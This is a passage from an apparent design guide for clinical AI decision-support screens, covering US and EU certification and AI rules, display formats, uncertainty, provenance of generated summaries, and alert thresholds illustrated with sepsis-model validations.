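### Source attributes in US health records

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs the federal programme that certifies health-record software. Certification is voluntary for vendors, but National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* explains that providers need certified software to participate in a Medicare programme that affects their payments. Survey data in The Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) show that 99% of hospitals and 91% of physicians had a certified record in 2024,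 so a certification rule can change what the software does in almost every US hospital.

ONC used this power in its 2024 rule *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, known as HTI-1. The rule required certified software to give users access to information about how developers had designed, trained and evaluated predictive tools, including whether anyone had tested a tool for fairness. Vendors had to comply from 31 December 2024, according to JD Supra's *Understanding ONC’s Health AI Transparency and Risk Management Regulatory Framework*.

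The rule's term for the individual facts was "source attributes". Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) counts 31 of them for a predictive tool such as a sepsis alert. They covered the tool's developer and funder, intended use and patients, known risks, training data, validation and performance, and maintenance and monitoring plans. A nurse who wanted to know whether the developer had validated a score on patients like hers could, in principle, have found out from the record.

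ONC specified the content of this information more closely than its position on the screen. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) quotes the requirement for a "plain language description", which end users could reach "via direct display, drill down, or link out". A vendor could therefore comply by linking to another page instead of putting the information next to an alert.

The duty also applied only to predictive tools that a vendor supplied as part of its certified software, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026). ONC put the same limit on the accompanying duty to manage risks. If the hospital bought the ward score from another company and connected it to the record system, the record vendor would not have had to supply the score's attributes.

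HTI-1 also covers responses to alerts. According to the regulation's wording in ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025), certified software must let users give electronic feedback on "evidence-based" interventions and make that feedback available for export, with at least the intervention, the action taken, any comment, the user, the date and the location. ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) explains that most rules-based tools fall into the evidence-based category. The ward score is a predictive model, so this duty does not cover it. The record has to collect a nurse's comment on a rule-based reminder but need not collect her comment on a deterioration alert, although the hospital would probably learn more from the second.

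### What HTI-5 removes

ONC published a new rule, HTI-5, on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 28 December 2026, apart from some parts that start on 1 January 2027. The proposal, ONC (2025), would have removed 34 of the programme's 60 criteria. The final rule removes 14 and revises seven, including the one on decision support. National Law Review sets out what that criterion loses:

- the duty to support source attributes
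- the duty to let users see and change them
- the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools.

The feedback requirement for evidence-based tools remains. Vendors may also keep the source attributes in their products, since ONC does not require them to remove a function when it removes a criterion.

HTI-5 also changes the safety-enhanced design criterion. Until now, vendors have had to run summative usability tests on certain functions, with representative users performing critical tasks on the finished interface, and report the results. Under HTI-5, vendors only attest that they meet the criterion. ONC kept separate criteria on quality management and accessible design, but neither replaces a test in which nurses try to find and answer an alert. For the ward score, the change removes a source of evidence about the host's part of the screen.

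In its rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ONC argues that removing burdensome requirements will give developers more time for providers' specific needs. It also expects lower barriers to entry to give providers more choice. ONC has a more specific reason for source attributes. National Law Review reports that developers told the agency most clinical users did not engage with these attributes.

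Low use is plausible because vendors could comply by providing a link, and a nurse answering an alert has no time to read 31 attributes. But it is weak evidence that the information had no value. The reports came from developers, who bore the cost of complying, and the rule had applied to vendors for less than two years. Clinicians' use is also a poor measure of the information's value to others who need it. An informatics team deciding whether to buy a tool might read the attributes carefully once and never open them again.

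Commenters raised similar objections before the rule was final. A letter hosted by the American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP, 2026) urged ONC not to remove the duties without another way to give end users the information. It also asked ONC, if the duties stayed, to collect and publish users' views on which parts were useful. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that ONC received more than 6,400 comments and that the American Hospital Association wanted to keep the decision-support criterion unchanged.

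According to The Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026), hospital and clinician commenters objected that the change would shift the burden of vetting AI onto providers. Others warned that functions could return as paid extras. ONC replied that customers probably pay for these functions already and may now be able to see what each one costs. In its economic analysis, ONC assumes that developers will invest their savings in new technology rather than directly cut prices. On ONC's assumptions, a hospital will have more to check for itself and should not expect a lower bill.

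ONC has indicated that it may return to AI oversight in a later rule, possibly HTI-6. Until then, a hospital that wants source attributes has to ask for them in its contracts with the record vendor and the model's developer. "Auditing the interface in use" covers researchers' proposals for replacing these attributes.

HTI-5 is in tension with the FDA's guidance. The FDA exempts some software from device regulation because clinicians can review the basis for its recommendations, and much of the information it asks developers to provide overlaps with the source attributes. ONC dropped those attributes partly because clinicians were not reading them. If ONC is right, the FDA's exemption may depend on a review that seldom happens. A developer that wants the exemption must still make the information available, even where the certification rules no longer require it. The company that makes the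 ward score cannot use the exemption, but a hospital buying exempt tools can ask whether anyone has watched a clinician use the explanation.

### The EU AI Act, line by line

The EU's AI Act classes a medical device that contains AI as high-risk if an outside body has to assess the device before sale. The company is then the "provider" and the hospital is the "deployer". The table lists the parts of Articles 13, 14 and 26 that affect the screen, with an interpretation of how each applies to the ward score.

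| Provision | What it requires | What it could mean for the ward score |
|---|---|---|
| Article 13(1) | Providers make the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately | A nurse can tell what 0.34 refers to and what period it covers |
| Article 13(3)(b) | Instructions give the purpose, accuracy, known risks and, where relevant, results for particular groups and means of explaining the output | The company supplies these facts, but they may stay in a manual |
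| Article 13(3)(d) | Instructions describe the measures for human oversight, including technical aids to interpretation | The hospital gets a written list of what the screen has to support |
| Article 14(1) | Providers include suitable interface tools so that people can oversee the system during use | The company cannot leave oversight to hospital policy alone |
| Article 14(4)(a) | Overseers can understand the system's limits and detect anomalies and malfunctions | A failed connection looks different from a low score |
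| Article 14(4)(b) | Overseers can remain aware of automation bias | Training, screen design or both; the Act does not prescribe a method |
| Article 14(4)(c) | Overseers can interpret the output correctly | The card gives the meaning of the score as well as the number |
| Article 14(4)(d) | Overseers can disregard, override or reverse the output | The nurse can reject an alert |
| Article 14(4)(e) | Overseers can intervene or halt the system safely | Someone can switch the alerts off, and the wards find out |
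| Article 26(2) | Deployers give oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support for it | A nurse who disagrees with the score has the authority to act on her own judgement |
| Article 26(5) | Deployers monitor the system, inform the provider where relevant, and suspend use if they see a risk | The hospital has a way to collect reports from the wards |
| Article 26(6) | Deployers keep the logs under their control for at least six months | The hospital finds out which logs the record vendor holds |

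The duties in Article 14(4) apply as far as they are appropriate and proportionate, which leaves room for argument about each row. For example, a company could try to meet the duty on automation bias with a paragraph in the training material, and a regulator might not accept that. Article 14 also lets the provider build some oversight measures into the product and identify others for the deployer to carry out, so the hospital should find out early which measures the company has left to it.

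The record vendor fits neither role clearly, because it did not develop the ward score and does not use it on patients. The company that developed the score can promise an override button under Article 14, but in some record systems only the vendor can supply one, so the hospital has to secure the button by contract.

Article 86 gives patients a right to have the hospital explain an AI system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the patient must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only to systems in Annex III of the Act, which lists sensitive uses, and not to systems that are high-risk only because they are medical devices. Annex III includes triage of emergency patients, so Article 86 probably doesn't cover the ward score but would probably cover a version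 that ranked patients arriving in the emergency department. A hospital using that version would need a record of what the screen showed at the time in order to explain the score's role.

The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices. The duties will apply to systems already on the market by the relevant date only if their design later changes significantly. A hospital that installs the ward score before August 2028 may therefore never benefit from the requirements of Article 14 unless it writes them into its contract.

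In December 2025 the European Commission proposed changing how the Act covers medical devices by moving them to a different section of the annex that lists regulated products. Articles 13, 14 and 26 would then no longer apply directly to most AI devices, although the Commission could add similar requirements to device law later. Anyone planning for 2028 should first check the status of that proposal.

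### How the EU's device rules differ

The EU's Medical Device Regulation has applied since May 2021, so the ward score has to meet it. Unlike American law, the regulation doesn't exempt software whose basis a clinician can review. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment belongs at least in class IIa, and in a higher class if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. A company may therefore need an outside assessment even if it explains every input on the screen.

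The regulation's interface requirements are more general than the AI Act's. Manufacturers must reduce the risk of use error as far as possible, taking into account the device's ergonomic features, the place of use and the users' training and experience. The regulation does not mention automation bias or require an override. A good risk analysis would cover both, since a nurse who assumes nothing is wrong because no alert appeared is making a foreseeable error. But the manufacturer decides how to address the problem and must then convince the assessor that its approach is adequate (the relevant usability standards are covered under "Writing the requirements and testing them before use").

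The regulation could also affect a hospital that changes the product, because anyone who modifies a device already in use in a way that may affect its compliance can take on the manufacturer's obligations. Moving a threshold within the range the manufacturer has tested should not have that effect, but the hospital might take on those obligations if it moves the threshold outside that range or rewrites the message so that the score seems to rule out deterioration.

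### Safety standards and device policy in the United Kingdom

In England, two NHS standards apply to health software whether or not it is a medical device. DCB0129 covers manufacturers and DCB0160 covers the organisations that deploy the software. Both require a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician. They also require a hazard log, which lists what could go wrong, how serious it would be and what reduces the risk. The manufacturer and the deploying organisation each summarise their case for safety in a written report.

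The two standards cover all the parties involved in the interface, though neither specifies what a screen should look like. The record vendor and the ward score's company are both manufacturers under DCB0129, and the hospital has its own duties under DCB0160. An entry in the hospital's log might read "nurse takes a closed alert panel as a sign of low risk", with an automatic failure message as the control. The record vendor would have to build that message, and the company would have to test that its server triggers it. But the log contains only the hazards that somebody thought of, so a team that has never watched nurses use the panel could easily leave this one out.

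In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) still regulates devices under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002. These regulations predate modern AI and put much decision-support software in the lowest risk class, where manufacturers declare their own compliance. The MHRA has said it intends to move some of this software into higher classes. In September 2025 it launched a national commission to advise on a new framework for AI in health care, and it planned to publish the framework in 2026. Because a product's class may change, a company entering the British market should check it again shortly before launch.

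The MHRA's most direct advice on the interface is in the transparency principles for machine-learning devices that it published with the FDA and Health Canada in June 2024. Under these non-binding principles, manufacturers should consider who needs information, where on the interface it should appear and at what point in the work. The MHRA has also studied explanations in a simulation (see "Deciding how the output is explained").

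### Rules, parties and dates

The table brings the rules together for the ward score and similar tools. "Company" means the firm that sells the AI tool.

| Rule | Interface element | Responsible party | Date in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Cures Act exemption, as the FDA reads it | Basis for the recommendation, inputs, missing data, wording | Company | Statute since December 2016; current guidance since January 2026, not binding |
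| FDA draft on AI-enabled devices | Description of the screens, labelling, tests of understanding | Company | Draft of January 2025, not for implementation |
| HTI-1 source attributes | Facts about the tool, on the screen or through a link | Record vendor, for tools it supplies | 31 December 2024 to 28 December 2026 |
| Feedback duty, kept in HTI-5 | Users' responses to evidence-based alerts | Record vendor | In force |
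| Safety-enhanced design after HTI-5 | Attestation in place of summative usability tests | Record vendor | HTI-5 takes effect on 28 December 2026 |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Interpretable output, override, stop control, instructions | Company | 2 August 2028 for medical devices |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Trained overseers, monitoring, logs | Hospital | 2 August 2028 for medical devices |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Explanation to the patient, for Annex III uses only | Hospital | In practice from 2 December 2027 |
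| EU Medical Device Regulation | Risk of use error | Company | May 2021 |
| DCB0129 (England) | Hazards in the product, including its screens | Company and record vendor | In force |
| DCB0160 (England) | Hazards in the local set-up | Hospital | In force |
| UK Medical Devices Regulations 2002 | Safety of the device as a whole | Company | In force; reform planned |

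## Deciding what the screen shows

The rules leave most of the screen's content to the company, the record vendor and the hospital. Together they choose whether the output is a probability, a risk band, a ranked list of options, a single recommendation or free text, and whether it covers one patient or a whole ward. They also choose what users can see about uncertainty, missing data and the model itself.

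### One skin-cancer model, several displays

An early experiment shows how much the form of a model's output can matter when the model stays the same. In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, Tschandl, Rinner, Kittler and colleagues (2020) trained an image model to sort pigmented skin lesions into seven diagnoses, three of them malignant. They displayed its output in three ways: a probability for each diagnosis, a single probability that the lesion was malignant, or a gallery of similar images with known diagnoses. A fourth display showed how often 511 earlier human raters had chosen each diagnosis.

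The 302 participants came from 41 countries, and more than half were board-certified dermatologists. In each online test they diagnosed 28 images, first alone and then with one of the displays. The seven probabilities raised their accuracy from 63.6% to 77.0%, and the human raters' frequencies also improved it. The malignancy probability and the gallery did not, although both came from the same model as the seven probabilities. Participants spent an average of 16.5 seconds with the gallery, compared with 4.6 seconds with the seven probabilities, and looked at fewer of the gallery's images as they went on.

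Tschandl and colleagues conclude that the display should fit the task. A malignancy probability of 84% doesn't help a doctor choose between three malignant diagnoses, but it might help them decide whether to take a biopsy.

The most useful display could also lower accuracy when its output was wrong. In a follow-up with 155 raters, Tschandl and colleagues altered some outputs to give a random wrong diagnosis the highest probability. The median change in accuracy was +9.5% with the genuine outputs and −6.3% with the altered ones. Both experts and beginners were susceptible to the altered outputs.

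*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) reports the opposite tendency in a later experiment with dermatologists. Participants adopted the AI's advice in only 10% of cases where they were wrong and the AI was right, and kept their own answer in 86% of cases where they were right and the AI was wrong. The conflicting results mean that a hospital cannot predict from published studies alone how closely its staff will follow AI advice shown in a given format. They don't show which display is better, because the two experiments differ in more than their displays.

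### Number, band, options or recommendation

| Form | What speaks for it | How it fails | How the failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw probability | Clinicians can tell a borderline case from an extreme one | Without a period or a comparison, readers make up their own cut-offs | Nurses respond differently to the same score |
| Risk band | Quick to read and easy to tie to a protocol | Patients at opposite ends of a band look the same | The sickest patients in the "high" band wait as long as the others |
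| Ranked options | Alternatives stay in view | Readers favour the top option and drop anything low on the list or missing from it | Clinicians rarely record a diagnosis that the list leaves out |
| Single recommendation | Fastest to act on | It hides the alternatives and can persuade when it is wrong | Users agree with wrong recommendations almost as often as with right ones |
| Free text | Room for context, history and reservations | Fluent wording covers gaps and errors | Colleagues find facts in the record that the text contradicts or omits |

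There is some direct evidence on whether to show a number or a band. In *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy*, Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025) asked 51 oncologists to estimate the life expectancy of three invented patients with advanced lung cancer. The oncologists then saw one sentence from a hypothetical algorithm and estimated again. Some sentences gave a range (such as 18 to 24 months), some compared the patient with the doctor's other patients (such as "in comparison to your entire panel, he has a poor prognosis"), and some did both.

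An estimate counted as accurate if it fell within 33% of a figure from a published prognostic index, and 54.9% of estimates met that standard at first. The range raised accuracy by 27.4 percentage points and the combination by 33.4. The comparison alone added 2.0, which is indistinguishable from no effect. But Parikh and colleagues had centred the ranges on the same figures they used to mark the answers, so an oncologist could score as accurate by copying the range. The experiment shows that clinicians adopt a number they can use, but not that a real model would improve their estimates as much.

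The oncologists also recommended palliative care and planning conversations about as often as before. A better estimate may therefore change nothing if the reader doesn't connect it with an action, which is an argument for adding a recommendation. The risk of adding one is visible in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (2026), where clinicians diagnosed 62.5% of cases correctly when the software suggested the right diagnosis and 40.0% when it suggested a wrong one. Their confidence did not follow the software's accuracy, so asking users how sure they feel would not have revealed the problem. (The experiment on police calls in an earlier section compares recommendations with neutral flags.)

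A ranked list is a compromise. When the skin-cancer raters changed their diagnosis, they almost always moved to the AI's first choice. When they kept a diagnosis that differed from the AI's first choice, the AI had usually ranked theirs second or third. A correct diagnosis near the bottom of the list would therefore have had little chance of being chosen.

### One patient or the whole ward

A card about one patient suits the nurse looking after that patient, while a list sorted by score suits a charge nurse deciding whom to see first. Sheng and colleagues found that clinical interfaces commonly show a patient against a comparable group, and that this matches how clinicians already work.

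A list can mislead because a patient's position depends on everyone else. If three sicker patients arrive, a patient may drop from second place to fifth even though their ward score has risen from 0.34 to 0.40. A six-hour-old score can also appear above a new one with nothing to show which is older. A hospital can detect both problems by checking whether nurses' visits follow list position more closely than changes in the score, and how many patients who deteriorated were in the lower half of the list. Since the oncologists gained little from relative standing alone, each row should show the score, whether it is rising or falling, and when it was last calculated.

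### Which information changed decisions about sepsis

Many displays combine several pieces of information, and a study of the whole screen cannot easily separate their effects. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues, 2026) examined the pieces separately in treatment decisions for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The main choices were whether to give fluids, drugs that raise blood pressure (vasopressors) or drugs that remove fluid (diuretics). Guidelines leave much of this to clinicians' judgement.

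The researchers first followed six intensive care teams on their rounds. They then asked 25 fellows, physicians in advanced specialist training, to think aloud while planning treatment for four difficult cases from real records. Each fellow had an AI display for three cases and none for the fourth. The seven displays combined eight kinds of information, all calculated from the 100 most similar patients in one hospital's data.

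| What the physicians saw | What happened |
|---|---|
| Features the patient shared with similar patients | No influence that the researchers could observe |
| Features unusual for such a patient | 4 of 5 who saw a flag for past heart-valve disease looked further, and decided that the patient could tolerate more fluid |
| A risk score | High and low scores could strengthen confidence in a plan; middling ones prompted small trial treatments to learn more |
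| A difference in risk between plans | Some chose the plan with the better predicted outcome |
| How often other clinicians chose a plan | Very low numbers led some to drop their own plan |
| Whether most clinicians had agreed | In one case, everyone who saw a consensus against vasopressors gave fluids |
| The mention of a possible plan | 12 of 19 considered diuretics, against 1 of 6 without AI; 9 of the 12 gave them |
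| A recommended plan | All 6 accepted one that matched most participants' own assessment; many rejected plans that did not |

The most important result for a designer is that merely mentioning an option on the screen can act as advice, even if nobody labels it a recommendation. If the ward score's card offers "order fluids" in a menu, the hospital should expect more orders for fluids and should have a clinical reason for including it. The figures on other clinicians' choices need similar care, because a common treatment may still be the wrong one.

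Sivaraman and colleagues did not measure whether physicians' decisions improved, and the cases had no agreed right answer. Only five or six physicians saw each display for any one case, and every display combined several pieces of information. The findings are a good source of ideas to test but weak grounds for requiring any single item on the screen.

### Uncertainty and missing inputs

A score of 0.34 already expresses uncertainty about the patient, but it doesn't show how far a nurse can trust it. The score may rest on complete data from a typical patient or on two observations from an unusual one. The screen can show uncertainty about the score itself with a range, with a label such as "low confidence", or by withholding the score.

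There is little evidence on which way of displaying certainty works best. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026), a review, found only two studies that tested displaying the AI's certainty. In one, clinicians diagnosed better when they could see how certain the AI was, but their performance fell when the stated certainty was high. A hospital can check for this drop by comparing how often users follow wrong outputs with and without a high-confidence label.

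Showing no uncertainty also causes problems. A radiologist interviewed for *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (2026) complained that "the software will never say that it doesn't know". Withholding unreliable outputs would address this, but *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that it also increased false negatives, in which clinicians miss a condition that is present. Users may also find missing outputs frustrating. Some sepsis displays gave no prediction for a plan that fewer than 10 of the 100 similar patients had received, and one physician said such a display had never really given an answer.

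When the tool withholds a score on the ward, the screen needs to display a separate message, such as "No score: no blood pressure since 08:00". The nurse needs to know that the tool is not monitoring the patient until someone enters a reading. Cases where a patient deteriorated while no score was available show that this safeguard has failed.

If most patients lack one of the model's blood tests on any given day, clinicians will soon stop reading a missing-data notice that appears on every card. The company could rerun the model with plausible low and high values for the missing test, and show the notice prominently only when the result would cross the alert threshold. The same check works for a strange value, such as a heart rate of 20 that somebody probably meant to enter as 120. The notice should name the input and give its age, rather than just read "incomplete data", so that a nurse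 knows what to measure.

### Intended use and model version

Users who are told nothing about a tool's testing may assume it is reliable. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026) describes experiments in which physicians were not told whether the AI had been validated. Its authors think participants probably assumed the system was validated and free of errors, but they did not test this.

Showing clinicians more facts does not necessarily help them. In *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians wanted to know how to use and act on an output, while the experts put more weight on technical characteristics and performance figures. The 2026 review also found a study in which sharing performance figures increased clinicians' trust, but more trust is useful only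 if the tool is trustworthy.

The ward score's card should state any limit on its intended use that applies to the patient at hand, for example "Not tested in pregnancy". If alerts appear without such a notice for patients outside the tested group, the display has failed. The model's version and date can sit behind a click, since few nurses will need them during a shift, but the record should store them with every score. Otherwise, if nurses report more frequent alerts, nobody can tell whether the patients or the software changed.

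### Three versions of one message

Suppose the ward score predicts 24 hours ahead and a patient scores 0.34. The laboratory has returned no blood results since yesterday, so the model has filled the gap with average values. The interpretations below are predictions, and the hospital would need to check them by asking nurses what each message means to them.

| Message | What a nurse may assume | Why that may be wrong |
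|---|---|---|
| "Deterioration score 0.34" | The risk is modest, because 0.34 is well below a half, and the score uses complete data | The alert threshold may be far below 0.34, and the message hides the missing results |
| "High deterioration risk. Reassess now." | This patient will probably deteriorate | If the score is accurate, about 66 in 100 such patients will not, and a patient who scores 0.90 gets the same words |
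| "34 in 100 patients like this deteriorate within 24 h. No blood results since yesterday. Reassess now." | Someone has checked the figure on this ward's patients | The figure may come from another hospital, and the missing results could move the risk either way |

The third message has 101 characters, so it fits on a CDS Hooks card. It also gives the nurse a specific task, arranging the blood test. But it contains the strongest factual claim of the three, so the hospital should use it only after comparing predicted with actual deterioration on its own wards.

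### Generated text

Draft notes and record summaries have no score to inspect, so a doubtful sentence looks like any other. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) points out that summarising involves choosing which information matters and how firmly to state it. Those choices can change the clinical meaning even when the summary is fluent and largely accurate. If the record contains "possible pneumonia, awaiting X-ray" and the summary contains "pneumonia", the diagnosis can be traced to the record, but the summary omits the uncertainty. General practice trainees in *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* (2026) described a similar problem with chatbots, whose answers could sound certain, with their limits becoming apparent only when a user challenged them.

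Omissions are harder to spot than errors because nothing on the screen marks them. A summary can leave out a penicillin allergy even when the record supports every sentence in it. Biro and colleagues list omissions and unsupported statements as separate measures, and a hospital should ask a vendor for both. Fixed headings also help, because an "Allergies" heading followed by "none found in the record" prompts the clinician to ask about allergies. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* (2025) used a predefined list of items for heart failure and linked key details to the source documents. In a pilot, physicians who relied on the summaries often reviewed charts faster without losing accuracy.

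A designer can also restrict the AI to a set list of findings. *Co-Annotator* (Li, Freeman and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that uses such a list to draft comments on retinal scans, which the doctor then edits. Trainee eye doctors documented 5.8 findings per diseased eye with the drafts and 2.3 without them. They kept 83% of the tool's suggestions, though a finding they kept could still be wrong. The trainees repeatedly asked for a link from each finding to the part of the scan that produced it, which Li and colleagues have not yet built.

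A cited medical paper may not exist, or its identifier may lead to an unrelated paper, as *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) found with plausible-looking identifiers from leading language models. Software can look up a PubMed number, the standard identifier for a medical paper, in under 10 seconds, whereas a person needs two to five minutes to trace and check an author-and-year reference. But a lookup cannot detect whether a real paper supports the claim. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) notes that citations usually point to a whole paper or web page, so the reader has to find the relevant passage, and that the presence of a citation alone can falsely reassure the reader. It tests whether models can supply word-for-word supporting quotes instead.

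A hospital could require the following of any display of generated text:

- Each statement about the patient opens the exact sentence or result behind it, with its date and author.
- Each claim from the literature comes with the supporting passage, and software has confirmed that the reference exists.
- Words such as "possible" and "family history of" survive from the record into the summary.
- The summary lists the documents it covers and any that the software could not read.

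In *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface*, Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman (2026) describe a display of the first kind, which they built because links to whole documents left clinicians searching through long notes. One of the three works for the company Abstractive Health.

Such links protect patients only if someone opens them. In *Physicians’ use of a digital tool with information views*, physicians opened 252 links during 87 reviews of complex records, an average of 2.9 per review, but the average was 5.8 for one case and 0.9 for another. Some of those clicks may have been ordinary reading. People wrote the tool's summaries, according to *Development of a digital tool to support overview in complex patient cases*, so physicians may treat AI summaries differently.

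Chatbot users outside medicine check even less. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) found that people hovered over or clicked on fewer than 25% of references on every platform, yet remained satisfied, even with systems whose references were less accurate. *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (2026) found no correlation between physicians' satisfaction and the quality of the citations, and warns against relying on physicians to catch bad information from these tools.

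Links are therefore most useful to a clinician who already has a doubt, and a hospital should not rely on them as its main protection against errors. It can also automatically check the text against the patient's record, as *VeriFact* does (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025). But a check that starts from the sentences in a summary will not find a penicillin allergy that the summary left out. To find a missing allergy, the software has to start from the record and look for each allergy in the summary.

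## Deciding when the output appears

A clinician may ignore a well-written message because it is the twentieth that day, or read it too late to act. Four choices determine when clinicians see an output: the alert threshold, the event that makes the software run, whether the message interrupts the user, and whether clinicians record their own judgement before they see the AI's.

### The same model at two thresholds

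Suppose the hospital can set the ward score's alert threshold at 0.06 or at 0.25. The table compares the two settings for 1,000 patients, of whom 50 deteriorate.

| | Threshold 0.06 | Threshold 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 60% |
| Specificity | 90% | 98% |
| Correct alerts | 40 (80% of 50) | 30 (60% of 50) |
| False alerts | 95 (10% of 950) | 19 (2% of 950) |
| All alerts | 135 | 49 |
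| PPV | 30% (40 of 135) | 61% (30 of 49) |
| Deteriorating patients without an alert | 10 | 20 |

The model gives every patient the same score in both columns. Raising the threshold removes 86 alerts, 10 of which were correct. If a nurse needs 10 minutes to reassess a patient, the lower threshold adds about 14 hours of nursing time per 1,000 patients, or 86 minutes for each extra deteriorating patient it finds. Whether that is a good use of time depends on how much an early visit helps these patients and what the nurses would otherwise be doing.

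The table also assumes that nurses answer every alert. At the higher threshold, they would reach 30 deteriorating patients. To reach as many at the lower threshold, they would have to answer at least three-quarters of the 40 correct alerts. Alert fatigue, in which people stop reading alerts because most need no action, could push the response rate below that level, so a hospital that lowers its threshold could end up helping fewer patients.

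PPV also falls where deterioration is rarer. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the lower threshold would produce 114 alerts on a ward where only 20 in 1,000 patients deteriorate, and 16 of those alerts (14%) would be correct. A single hospital-wide threshold can therefore make alerts least reliable on the wards where deterioration is rarest.

### What hospitals learned from sepsis alerts

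Epic released a model for predicting sepsis in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues published an external validation, a test of the model on another institution's patients. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* gives their results for 38,455 hospitalisations: the model identified 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct. Its AUROC was 0.63. AUROC is the probability that a model scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 across several validations.

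Many of the model's correct predictions also came too late to be useful. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that the model identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases overall, but in only 63% when researchers limited it to data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and in 53% before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The model used antibiotics as an input, so it could score well partly by detecting that a physician was already worried. In 2023, staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts.

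The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins, had better results in a five-hospital study that Adams and colleagues published in 2022. They measured what happened to patients when clinicians responded to alerts, whereas Wong and colleagues had measured how accurately a model recognised sepsis. Among 6,877 patients with sepsis, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 1.7–5.1) when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* calls this rare prospective evidence that an alert can affect outcomes. But the study did not randomly assign clinicians to respond quickly, so differences between patients or staff may explain part of the gap.

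*Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* describes how the developers of TREWS, after feedback from clinicians, also made it wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before raising an alert. Waiting shortens the warning time but gives the clinician something concrete to check. In 469,419 patient encounters, TREWS raised 31,591 alerts. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of them, usually within three hours, and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they evaluated. That is much higher than the 13% for Epic's model, but the two systems differed in training data, definition of sepsis and staff support as well as in timing.

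A randomised trial in Thailand gives firmer evidence that sepsis alerts can speed up treatment. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reports that 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour of reaching the emergency department, compared with about 60% under standard care.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, and 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. For each system, they found the threshold at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. The last column shows how much earlier the correct alerts would have come than the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture.

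| Health system | Threshold (scores run from 0 to 100) | Specificity | PPV | Median warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 83% | 13% | 7.1 hours |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 88% | 26% | 3.4 hours |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 94% | 25% | 1.4 hours |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 96% | 20% | 3.2 hours |

The new version did better at every site than the old one, whose PPV at the same sensitivity was 7% to 14%. But even at the best site, about three in four of the new version's alerts were false. The thresholds also differed widely, although each health system had adjusted the model to its own past patients. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. The hospital therefore has to check the ward score's default threshold on its own patients. Silent running before launch, covered under "Writing the requirements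 and testing them before use", is one way to do this.

These PPVs count each hospital stay once, but the model produces a new score every 15 minutes. When Wong and colleagues counted every score above the threshold as an alert, and called it correct if sepsis followed within 12 hours, they found 21 to 35 alerts for each correct one. A hospital comparing two products should check that both companies count the same way.

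Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours substantially reduced the number of alerts, but most of the remaining ones were still false. For the ward score, a fixed silent period could also hide a patient's sharp decline after the first alert. The hospital could allow a new alert during that period if the score rises by a set amount.

Missing data can also delay an alert. Epic recommends ignoring the new model's scores in the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases met the criteria during that hour without a blood count, so the model could not provide a useful warning for them. Wong and colleagues excluded these cases from their accuracy figures. Their study did not measure whether the alerts saved lives.

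### Choosing the moment in the visit

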